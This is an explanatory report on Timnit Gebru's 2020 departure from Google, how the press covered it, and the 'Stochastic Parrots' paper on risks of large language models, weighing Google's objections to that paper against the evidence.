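# The Washington Post's coverage of Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and the dispute over AI ethics research

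## How did Timnit Gebru's employment at Google end?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) harms people, especially how it picks up racial and gender bias from its data. She worked at Google from September 2018 until December 2, 2020. She and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division, which studied bias and other harms of AI. Her job ended after a two-week dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. The Washington Post and other newspapers began covering the story the day after her exit. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

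Whether Gebru resigned or was fired depends on a handful of emails. Most of them are public, but the most important one, in which she raised the possibility of leaving, is known publicly almost entirely through other people's paraphrases.

### The people and the team

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), written for WIRED six months after the event, gave the fullest reconstruction of her exit. Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa, came to the United States as a refugee and earned a PhD at Stanford in computer vision, the field of making software interpret images. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published evidence that commercial services that detect gender from faces were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She also co-founded Black in AI, an organization for Black AI researchers.

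Mitchell had come to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed a small ethics group there in late 2017. She persuaded a hesitant Gebru to join by offering to lead it with her. By 2020 the team had about a dozen members, some of them social scientists. It mainly did research but also tried to change products. The team introduced "Model Cards", short documents describing where an algorithm works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. They got Gmail's suggested replies changed so that they no longer defaulted to "he" for an engineer. They also helped persuade Google to sell a face recognition service that identified only public figures, and only to vetted media customers.

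Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran AI researcher. Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, and Kacholia reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean stayed at the company until 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that he was leaving to found a startup.

Gebru's relations with management were strained well before the paper. Two months after she arrived, she wrote about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women to Brain Women and Allies, an internal email list at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. Dean and a human resources representative called her in to discuss it. In a December 14 interview, she told MIT Technology Review that when she was up for a management role, Bengio had to pass on a question from above about whether she knew she could be fired. Some colleagues found her hard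 to work with. One Google researcher, speaking anonymously to Simonite, called her behavior "very far outside the norm" and thought it made people avoid certain subjects around her.

### How Google reviewed papers

Every paper that Google researchers wrote for a journal or conference first had to pass the company's internal publication review. Dean described the rules in a December 3 email to staff, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Reviewers needed two weeks, often asked for changes, and sometimes judged a paper unsuitable to submit. Dean added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

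Google's review of research papers had long covered more than scientific quality. Simonite reported that managers delayed the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether Google should enter the subject, and that Mitchell's first paper there, on detecting smiles, took rounds of meetings with lawyers. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had watered down earlier results by objecting to wording. She expected a similar argument over edits this time.

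The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two decided to collaborate. It eventually had seven authors, five of whom worked at Google. All seven submitted it to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, scheduled for March 2021.

Accounts of the paper's review partly conflict. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline and had not waited for reviewers' comments. He also wrote that it "was approved for submission", without saying who approved it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, Gebru answered that her manager had approved it. Her supporters wrote in a petition, quoted in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*, that the approval came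 nearly two months before late November, which would be around the start of October. Both sides therefore accept that someone at Google cleared the paper, but they disagree about whether that clearance completed the review.

Gebru did not hide the project. In October she told Dean about the draft, and he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it". She said she had warned the public relations and policy staff before writing began, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and in two months had received only requests for updates from those staff.

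### From the order to retract to December 2

On Thursday, November 19, a week before Thanksgiving, Gebru received a calendar invitation at about 2 p.m. for a video meeting at 4:30. Nobody would tell her the subject. In the meeting, Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until Friday, November 27. "It's not even a discussion," Gebru said of the order in Inskeep's (2020) NPR interview, *Google Researcher Discusses Departure*.

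Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru still did not know who had written the criticisms, so she titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She answered the points she had managed to note down and asked how she might revise the paper. She sent the reply to Kacholia on November 27, hoping for "further conversation rather than just further orders".

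Kacholia answered on Monday, November 30, asking Gebru to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names. Gebru was by then driving across the country on a planned vacation. The same day, she asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on legal protection for AI ethics researchers, like that for whistleblowers.

On Tuesday, December 1, she sent two emails. News accounts often run them together, but they had different readers and did different things.

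The first email, whose full text is missing, went to Kacholia and concerned the paper. Gebru offered to take her name off it if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave after a delay.

Gebru sent the second email to the Brain Women and Allies list, and Platformer published it in full. Colleagues on the list had been compiling a document about how few women the research organization had hired that year, around 14 percent of new staff. Gebru advised them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that leaders had no incentive to hire women and faced no consequences for failing to. Without naming her paper, she described its handling as an example of "silencing marginalized voices". She did not mention resigning, and she closed by recommending pressure on leaders,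 including from outside the company, such as from Congress.

Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on the evening of Wednesday, December 2, when a member of her team messaged her, "You resigned??" Google had cut off her work account, and she found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox.

### Did she resign?

Google argues that Gebru set conditions for staying and that her statement that she would leave took effect when the company declined them. Dean told staff this on December 3, writing that the company accepted "her decision to resign from Google".

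Whether that holds depends on how she had phrased the alternative, and the surviving versions of her first email are not quite the same:

- Dean wrote that if Google did not meet her demands, "she would leave Google and work on an end date".
- Simonite's version is that she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team would not be too destabilized.
- In Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), she would work out a timeline for leaving with minimal disruption to the team.
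- An NPR story, WGCU's *Ousted Black Google Researcher* (2020), has her saying that she would talk to her manager about "a last date". Those three words are the only ones in the four versions that clearly come from the email itself.

All four accounts describe Gebru as prepared to leave, and she said so herself at the time. She told Bloomberg, in a report that Fortune (2020) also carried, that she had said she would resign and leave after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns. This is the best evidence for Google's side because it comes from her. It does not fit easily with her tweet that she "hadn't resigned" and had only "asked for simple conditions first".

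But all four versions also put the departure later, on a date still to be settled. Kacholia acknowledged this in her reply, which Gebru posted on Twitter and Heavy reproduced. She wrote that Google could not agree to "#1 and #2", respected Gebru's decision to leave and accepted her resignation, effective that day. She said the end "should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of Gebru's email to the women's list showed "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

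Kacholia gave a disciplinary reason for ending Gebru's employment immediately, and it concerned a different email, in which Gebru had not offered to resign. Without that reason, Google's description would be defensible, because an employer that receives notice may prefer not to have the person work it out. Gebru also had not yet had the conversation about a last date that she meant to have with Bengio, her manager. Bengio wrote publicly that he was "stunned". Nobody had consulted him beforehand, according to alphabetworkers (2020) in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, a newsletter by a former Google employee who sided strongly with Gebru.

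Gebru's account also needs correcting. She first tweeted that Dean had fired her for her email to the list. Kacholia's message gave that email only as the reason Gebru had to leave immediately. The stated reason for her leaving at all was that Google had refused her conditions. The people who wrote the petition thought the list email was a pretext, and they may be right, but Kacholia's wording doesn't show it.

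Dean's message to staff is the less reliable account of what happened on December 2. He left out that Google, not Gebru, had chosen the date, and he did not connect the second email with her departure. He described that email separately, as telling hundreds of people "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). He overstated what Gebru wrote, which was that the existing programs were futile and that colleagues should put their effort into holding leaders accountable.

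On balance, "fired" describes what happened on December 2 better than "resigned". Gebru had said she would leave later, under certain conditions, but Google ended her employment immediately and for its own reason. She might well have left within a few months anyway. She told Inskeep that her former team said Google had "resignated" her.

The public record cannot settle some of this. The exact text of the first email could still change the judgment, since "I will resign" and "we can discuss a last date" are different commitments. Kacholia's "#1 and #2" implies a numbered list, but the paraphrases differ on what the items were, and there may have been a third. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why Gebru's predictable resistance led to her ejection so quickly. Google told him that managers had been so guarded about the criticisms because they feared she would spread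 them around the company. Gebru suspected certain vice presidents and could not imagine Dean starting it, though she assumed he had approved it. She believed managers had wanted her out for some time because she spoke up about race and gender, which fits the earlier friction but is not proven by any document now public.

### The first two weeks

The petition appeared within two days, on an account that organizers of a 2018 employee walkout had used. Its signatories called the episode "unprecedented research censorship" and the dismissal retaliation. By the morning of December 4 it had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google staff, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). The signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and they wanted Google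 Research to commit to academic freedom. About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, other companies and civil society eventually signed.

In a December 9 memo to all staff, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai apologized that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" among employees about their place at the company, and he promised a review of what had led to it. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* noted that he called the departure neither a firing nor a resignation. Gebru replied on Twitter that she saw "no plans for accountability" in the memo.

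A week later, members of her former team wrote to Pichai. They asked him to reinstate her and to protect them from retaliation for supporting her. They also wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of command because they had "lost trust in her as a leader" (quoted in Fortune, 2020).

By December 17, nine Democratic members of Congress had written to Pichai asking him to clarify how Gebru had come to leave. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the group, which included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. MIT Technology Review's report on the letter, excerpted by alphabetworkers in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, listed three concerns: bias in large language models, the growing influence of companies over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity.

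## What did The Washington Post report, and what did other outlets add?

The members of Congress who wrote to Pichai cited MIT Technology Review's coverage, as alphabetworkers noted. The Washington Post also covered the story from the first day. Its three identifiable articles date from the week of Gebru's exit to the launch of her own institute a year later. This account of them relies on citations in other publications, which provide only a few facts, some of doubtful origin, and one quotation.

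### The Post's three articles

The Post published its first article, by Drew Harwell and Nitasha Tiku, on December 3, 2020, though later citations date it December 5. The headline called Gebru Google's star AI ethics researcher and one of a few Black women in the field, and added that she "says she was fired for a critical email".

Desmond (2020), in *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*, credited the Post with Gebru's remark about being "constantly dehumanized", from her email to the women's list, and with the report that Google might be researching consumer products that would write text hard to tell from a person's. His source was an early Post article, almost certainly Harwell and Tiku's, rather than Tiku's later piece. Desmond's article is dated December 30, but it is a reprint, and he wrote that Pichai had apologized "this week", which puts the original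 at around December 10.

The most useful point attributed to the Post is the one about products. If Google was planning to sell text generators, it had a commercial reason to care what its staff published about their dangers. But Desmond wrote only that Google "may be" researching them, and he did not say what evidence the Post had.

The Root's *Black Google Employee Said She Was Fired* also credited the Post, though less reliably, as its source for the dispute over the paper, Google's cutting off Gebru's email, and a line about face recognition software that "worked with near precision on White men". Platformer quoted nearly the same line from Bloomberg's Shelly Banjo and Mark Bergen, and The Root's description of the paper's co-authors is very close to a sentence in the Los Angeles Times. The Post may have been carrying Bloomberg's copy, as newspapers often do with agency stories, or The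 Root may have confused its sources. Either way, these details are poor evidence of what Harwell and Tiku found out themselves.

Tiku, who had earlier written a Wired feature about three years of misery inside Google, published her longer article on December 23, 2020. The Post's headline stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru for being a critic. No publication clearly attributes anything else to this article. *Google reportedly asked employees to 'strike a positive tone' in research paper* (2020), published by The Verge the same day, comes closest. It credits the Post with reporting that Gebru had contacted Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper in September. The Verge did not identify the Post article, but the date makes Tiku's the more likely source.

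That fact counts against Dean's account that the paper reached the company a day before its deadline. But it probably came from Gebru, who had said much the same to the women's list. Dean did not address the point in his message to employees. The Verge added, without citing a source, that the authors had until the end of January 2021 to make changes.

The third article, also by Tiku, appeared on December 2, 2021, and reported the launch of Gebru's institute.

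Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021, between the second and third articles. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) and Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) reported it that day. No evidence has turned up that the Post published its own reporting on the firing, but this is a weak basis for concluding that it didn't. Mitchell announced the news herself on Twitter and Google gave Axios a statement, so other outlets had little reason to cite the Post even if it ran a story.

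### What the headlines committed each outlet to

The Post's original headline attributed to Gebru the claim that Google fired her over an email, so it was accurate whether or not she had resigned. But Google News listed Harwell and Tiku's article under a shorter title, "Google fires AI researcher Timnit Gebru over critical email". Without "says", the Post was asserting both the firing and its cause. The evidence for the firing is good, but the evidence for the cause is mixed because Kacholia, in her reply, tied the email only to the timing. Publishers often write a second, shorter title for search engines, so the Post may have dropped the attribution just to save space.

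The December 23 headline went further because it attributed a motive to Google. Supporting that claim would require evidence of what the managers intended, and Simonite, with nearly six more months, could not even establish who had decided to stop the paper. The headline may still be right, since "critic" is broad enough to cover the paper, the email and two years of friction. But Google had told its staff that Gebru resigned, and the Post was now presenting her side of an open dispute as fact.

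The headline on Metz and Wakabayashi's (2020) New York Times article cited Gebru as saying she was fired over the paper. Their opening was slightly different. They wrote that, by her account, Google fired her after she criticized its approach to minority hiring and the biases in AI systems, and they then reported her tweet blaming an email. Naming the paper rather than the email as the cause makes the firing sound like censorship of research instead of a quarrel about a manager's conduct.

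Other outlets were divided in a similar way. The table lists the Post's short title alongside headlines from Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal, Reuters, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times.

| Outlet | Headline | Who asserts the firing | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post (short title) | "Google fires AI researcher Timnit Gebru over critical email" | The Post | Email |
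| The New York Times | "Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I." | Gebru | Paper |
| Bloomberg | "Google's Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email" | Gebru | Email |
| The Wall Street Journal | "Prominent AI Researcher Says Google Fired Her After Dispute Over Her Work, Impolitic Email" | Gebru | Both, loosely |
| Los Angeles Times | "Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity" | Gebru | Diversity, loosely |
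| Reuters | "Top AI ethics researcher says Google fired her; company denies it" | Gebru | None |
| The Verge | "Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru" | The Verge | None |

Of these, only Reuters put Google's denial in the headline. The Journal and the Los Angeles Times used "after", which strictly means only that one event followed the other, although most readers will infer that one caused the other.

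### Who established what

The earliest reports relied almost entirely on Gebru's tweets. When BNN Bloomberg (2020) ran the story, Gebru had not answered its questions and Google's representatives in Paris and Brussels had no immediate comment. BNN Bloomberg did report, based on the tweets, that she had made demands and said she would resign if Google refused them, which many later summaries left out.

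On December 3, Platformer published Gebru's email to the women's list and Dean's message to staff. KUNC (2020), a public radio station carrying NPR's report, credited Platformer's Casey Newton with reporting both first. The New York Times had also seen Gebru's email, but Platformer printed the full text, so anyone could compare it with Dean's description. Newton's introduction wrongly placed the email in the previous week and the firing a few days later, when they were only one day apart.

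The next day MIT Technology Review (2020) described the unpublished paper section by section, so the public could learn what was in the document Dean had criticized. Bloomberg, NPR and Wired obtained copies too. Simonite later wrote in Wired that the paper circulated among AI researchers "like samizdat", the banned writing that Soviet readers passed from hand to hand, and that sympathy for Gebru grew as the paper spread.

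Fortune reported on December 16 that Bloomberg had obtained the letter listing the demands of Gebru's former team. A later Bloomberg article, BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, covered the team's earlier history and described Gebru and Mitchell as valued experts and protective leaders who were also known inside Google as "agitators".

On December 23, the day of Tiku's longer article, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported on a Google policy that affected researchers other than Gebru. They had internal webpages describing a "sensitive topics" review, an extra check under which researchers consult legal, policy and public relations staff on listed subjects. Three current employees told them the review had begun in June. The reporters could not date the webpage they quoted, so those employees are the only source for the start date. *Google told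 its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), in The Star, was one of many reprints of the Reuters article.

Simonite's reconstruction followed in June 2021 and put Google's account beside Gebru's in more detail than the first reports could.

The Post does not appear to have been the first to publish any of these documents. *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020), a December 10 roundup in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), credited Platformer for the emails and Axios for Pichai's memo, and did not cite the Post's reporting. CJR covers the press, so its writer was paying attention to which outlet had published what first. But this is only one roundup, and it came out before Tiku's longer article. The Post may also have contributed interviews and context that nobody had reason to credit.

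### How far the coverage depended on Gebru

Gebru gave interviews to Bloomberg, NPR, MIT Technology Review and the Los Angeles Times within two weeks, while Google mostly did not talk to reporters. According to Fortune (2020), Google declined to discuss her departure and instead referred reporters to Dean's leaked email to employees. The company also declined to comment to Reuters and did not immediately answer Platformer or The Verge. Desmond asked for a statement and got nothing beyond Pichai's memo. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", which did not address the dispute.

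Several of the best-known details come from Gebru alone, or from colleagues who supported her. These include the meeting called at short notice, her early warning to the public relations staff, and the criticisms that Bengio could read aloud but not hand over. The Verge quoted her team's claim that Google applied its review rules "unevenly and discriminatorily", but her team had a stake in the outcome. Joy Buolamwini, whom NPR quoted on the damage to Google's credibility, was Gebru's former co-author.

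Some of the central facts do not depend on Gebru's word. Dean confirmed in his message that he and Kacholia had decided against the paper. Readers could reconstruct most of the sequence from what the two managers wrote, without relying on any interviews.

The coverage relied heavily on Gebru's interpretation of Google's motive, and readers had little to test it against. Google could have helped its case by releasing the reviewers' criticisms or letting someone explain them on the record. It did neither in the first weeks, and reporters can hardly be blamed for quoting the side that would talk. Still, Google's silence is not evidence that Gebru was right about the motive, because companies often refuse to discuss individual employees, whatever the merits of the case.

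Second-hand accounts also introduced mistakes. Google hired Gebru in 2018, not 2019 as CJR reported. CJR also said the staff petition called for her reinstatement, but that demand came from a later letter by her former team.

### The launch of DAIR

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on December 2, 2021, exactly a year after Google cut off her account. The Post's headline on Tiku's report began "Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago", without attributing the claim or giving a reason for the firing.

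DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) described a "community-rooted institute" that would counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research. Gebru wanted researchers to be able to publish findings about AI's harms openly, and she wanted the people they studied to receive credit or pay. She objected to community research that required its researchers to move to Silicon Valley, and she planned to hire people where they already lived.

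Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* contains the only quotation that can be confidently traced to Tiku's report. Gebru told the Post that she had been "frustrated for a long time about the incentive structures" around her work, and that none of them seemed to suit the research she wanted to do.

For example, in one of DAIR's first projects, researchers were using AI to analyze aerial images of South Africa to see how apartheid still shaped land use. In one region densely populated with poor people, they found that most vacant land had become housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017. The team planned to publish the data set along with a paper.

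DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew, which named the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations among the funders. DAIR's announcement gave no total and listed Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation, but not Rockefeller.

Foundation money freed Gebru from an employer's publication review, but she did not think it made her independent. In an article for The Guardian, which Tech Brew quoted, she argued that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control "big philanthropy". If she antagonized a funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. DAIR therefore planned to earn a growing share of its income from consulting on AI ethics, and Gebru called for governments to fund independent AI research directly.

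## What did the "stochastic parrots" paper say, and were Google's objections sound?

The paper that Google had ordered Gebru to retract, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021, three months after she left. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) presented it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which they had chosen the previous autumn. They asked what risks come with ever larger language models and whether anyone needs such models.

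The authors ran no experiments. Bender (2022), in slides for a talk also called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, described the paper as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis. According to the Environmental News Network, she considered it the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. Dean's main complaint was that the authors had ignored relevant research, which, if true, is a serious flaw in a survey.

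### The argument

In 2019 Google's BERT, a language model that it uses in its search engine, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two years later Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion, and the training text had grown from 16 gigabytes to 745. Bender and her co-authors began with the carbon emissions and expense of this growth. Their figures came from Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tons a year. It also estimated that a tiny gain in translation quality, 0.1 points on a standard scale, cost about $150,000 in computing, which few researchers can pay. The people most exposed to climate change also gain little from the results. Flooding had affected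 800,000 people in Sudan, for example, but nobody was building models of similar size for Sudanese Arabic.

"Stochastic Parrots" next argues that a huge data set of web text can still be narrow, because some people write far more of the web than others. The AI company OpenAI collected text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the text further. One data set used for Switch-C left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which would also remove some pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Web text also becomes outdated. Black Lives Matter changed how Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings, including past ones, but a model trained on older text keeps the older framing until someone pays to retrain it.

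Very large data sets are also hard to inspect. Researchers who examined GPT-2's training data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and her co-authors used the term "documentation debt" for data that nobody described at the start and that is too big to describe later.

They also argued that researchers were neglecting smaller and more carefully built systems. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of this work tried to raise scores on tests of language understanding, but other researchers had shown that models often passed those tests by picking up accidental cues in the questions. Bender and Alexander Koller had also argued earlier that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that training text contains only the forms. If so, better scores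 might bring the field no closer to machines that understand language.

The title comes from the last part of the argument. When people read a sentence, they imagine someone who meant something by it. According to "Stochastic Parrots", a language model has no such intention. It is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. This makes it a parrot, and a "stochastic" one because chance governs its output. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and nobody is accountable for what the text says. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that models would repeat stereotypes, that extremists would fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts, and that fluent translations would hide errors. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack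 them". The paper also warned that users could extract personal information that a model had memorized, and that larger models were more vulnerable to this.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* made fairly mild recommendations. It said researchers should weigh energy and money before starting a project, collect only as much data as they can afford to document, imagine in advance how the project might fail, and consult the people it could hurt. It also said that large models might improve captions for deaf people, and recommended marking machine-written text so that software could detect it. Its strongest language came at the end, where it called imitating human behavior "a bright line" in ethical AI development. In Simonite's account, quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, an academic who read the submitted version found it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected people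 to find it boring.

### Seven authors, four names

The published paper lists only four of its seven authors. Bender's slides list all seven: Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson of Google.

Gebru no longer needed Google's permission and appeared under her own name, with Black in AI as her affiliation. Mitchell, who still worked at Google when the final version was due on January 22, 2021, appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The affiliation seems to be a joke about the anonymous criticisms that Gebru had called "feedback from the Ether". Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson took their names off the paper.

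According to a note at the end of the paper, some co-authors "were required by their employer to remove their names". It also thanks Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson for their comments, along with Samy Bengio, the manager who had to read Google's criticisms aloud.

### The objection about notice

Colleagues who supported Gebru answered Dean's complaint about one day's notice with figures from Google's review process. They found that most approvals came right before a paper's deadline and 41 percent came after it, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Vice also reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and that Google approved it the next day. So Dean was probably right about the short notice, but many other papers had broken the same rule.

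Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, suggested why this mattered in a Twitter post, which Information Age reproduced in *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. He wrote that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then decide whom to apply them to. Google might have had a reason to be stricter with a paper about technology used in its search engine, but in that case its real objection would have been to the paper's subject, which Dean did not say.

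Accounts of the approval differ slightly. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported the colleagues' claim that Bengio and a subject expert first approved the paper in September, after nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Bender's slides say that Google cleared the paper before the authors submitted it to the conference, whose deadline was October 7, and that more than 30 people read it during the conference's own review. If she is right, those people read it too late to provide the review that Dean wanted before submission.

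Google had had the paper for about six weeks when Kacholia ordered the retraction on November 19, three times as long as Dean said reviewers needed. The authors still had another two months to revise it. Short notice would have justified a late review, but it does not explain why the authors could not respond to it.

### The objection about missing research

Dean gave two examples of research that he said the paper ignored: work showing that large models could be much more efficient, and work on reducing their bias. He did not name any studies in his email to staff. In MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, Bender replied that the draft already had 128 references, that she was "very open" to adding others, and that the conference would review it anyway.

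The number of references does not settle Dean's objection, because a long list can still leave out important work. The draft's content is better evidence. MIT Technology Review found that it did mention efforts to shrink models and cut their computing costs, as well as work on measuring bias, and that it argued these had not gone far enough. The final version has 158 references and covers several methods for making models smaller, tools for tracking energy use, and advice to train models where electricity is cleaner. It cites material that first appeared in January 2021, so at least some of the revision happened after Dean's complaint.

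Dean's point about bias is stronger. Even in its final version, "Stochastic Parrots" deals mainly with finding bias, and it explains well why automated checks fall short. For example, software that detects abusive language can rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalized group. The paper says much less about reducing bias in an existing model, and only briefly raises the possibility of further training on carefully chosen text. A reviewer could fairly have asked for more, and a few paragraphs would probably have been enough.

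He also said, in a statement quoted by Information Age, that describing risks without ways to reduce them "misses the mark". This is his weakest criticism, since the published paper has a section of recommendations and the draft also made suggestions.

Dean said Google wanted its internal review to rival that of academic journals. Le Roux replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers did judge the paper's quality. According to Bender, they finished their main reviews before the story broke, so they did not know who wrote it, and the conference accepted the paper on December 22.

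Whether the objections were sound is a separate question from whether Google was right to block the paper. A sound objection is usually a reason to revise a paper rather than block it. Even if every objection had been wrong, Google might still have argued that an employer can decide what appears under its name.

### The carbon figure

The 284-ton estimate is the best test of Dean's point about efficiency, because Google later published a correction. In April 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, put the true figure at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Dean was one of its nine authors, seven of whom worked at Google.

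The estimate was for an automated search that Google researchers had run to find a better version of the Transformer, the design behind large language models. The search tested about 15,000 designs over 979 million training steps. Strubell's group, which was outside Google, multiplied the number of chips by the number of steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip-hour. The table shows their calculation and the two corrections.

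| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell's group: full-size model, average US data center | 8 chips × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours × 0.2855 pounds | 626,000 pounds, or 284 tons |
| Patterson and colleagues: small model, average US data center | 1 chip × 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours × 0.2855 pounds | 33,500 pounds, or 15.2 tons |
| Patterson and colleagues: small model, Google's own equipment | 6.8 days × 24 hours × 200 chips × 208 watts × 1.10 for overhead × 0.431 kg per kilowatt-hour | 3.2 tons |

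Most of the gap arose because Strubell's group mistakenly assumed that Google had tested each candidate at full size. Google had used a smaller model and processed an eighth as much text at each step, so one chip could do the work of eight and each step took less than half as long. Together, these differences made the estimate almost 19 times too high.

The rest comes from Google's equipment. Its chips did about 3.3 times as much of this work per watt, and its data center in Georgia used less electricity for cooling and other overhead. Clean power did not contribute, since the electricity in Georgia was slightly dirtier than the average that Strubell's group had used in its estimate.

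In 2020, an outsider could in principle have calculated the 15-ton figure, because everything needed was in published papers. But Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers who ran the search, admitted that the details were scattered across several parts of the original paper and that Strubell's group had made a considerable effort. An outsider could not have calculated the 3.2-ton figure, because it depended on measurements of the chips' power use and on emissions data for a particular data center in a particular month. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, had released a public calculator, but its users needed to know where a model was trained, on what hardware and for how long.

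So it is hard to blame the authors for citing the best published number, which only Google could have corrected. If Google's reviewers had the lower figure in November 2020, they could have improved the paper by giving it to Gebru.

"Stochastic Parrots" did make a mistake of its own by treating the search as an ordinary part of training. Developers run such a search once and can reuse the result many times. Google used the resulting design to build a chatbot called Meena and avoided about 48 tons of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. Comparing the search with a person's yearly emissions was misleading even before the estimate was corrected from 284 tons, or 57 years of an average person's emissions, to 3.2 tons, or about eight months.

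The same Google paper also contains the best evidence for the wider concern in "Stochastic Parrots". Training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tons, almost twice the mistaken figure. But training Google's GShard, which had more than three times as many parameters, emitted only 4.3 tons, largely because the model used a small fraction of them for each word. Bender and her co-authors had written that environmental impact "scales with model size". The comparison shows that design and equipment can matter more, which was roughly Dean's point.

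Patterson and colleagues had an interest in making Google look efficient, but they published their calculations, and Strubell herself suggested improvements to the paper. They wrote that Bender and Gebru had raised "several legitimate issues" and agreed with earlier researchers that developers should publish their energy use. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported that outside estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. Outsiders will keep making such errors as long as companies withhold the data.

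### Which claims have lasted?

The warnings about data have held up well. Web text still reflects who writes it, and collecting more of it does not fix that. The call for documentation had some effect. In 2022, Bender asked whether documenting data and models had become more common and answered, "Yes, but…". The risk that readers will trust fluent text has, if anything, grown as the text has improved.

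AI researchers ignored the advice to look beyond size, and Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether the pursuit of larger models was leading researchers "down the garden path". This part of the paper has held up worst, because larger models, with further training to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers, could do far more than pass flawed tests.

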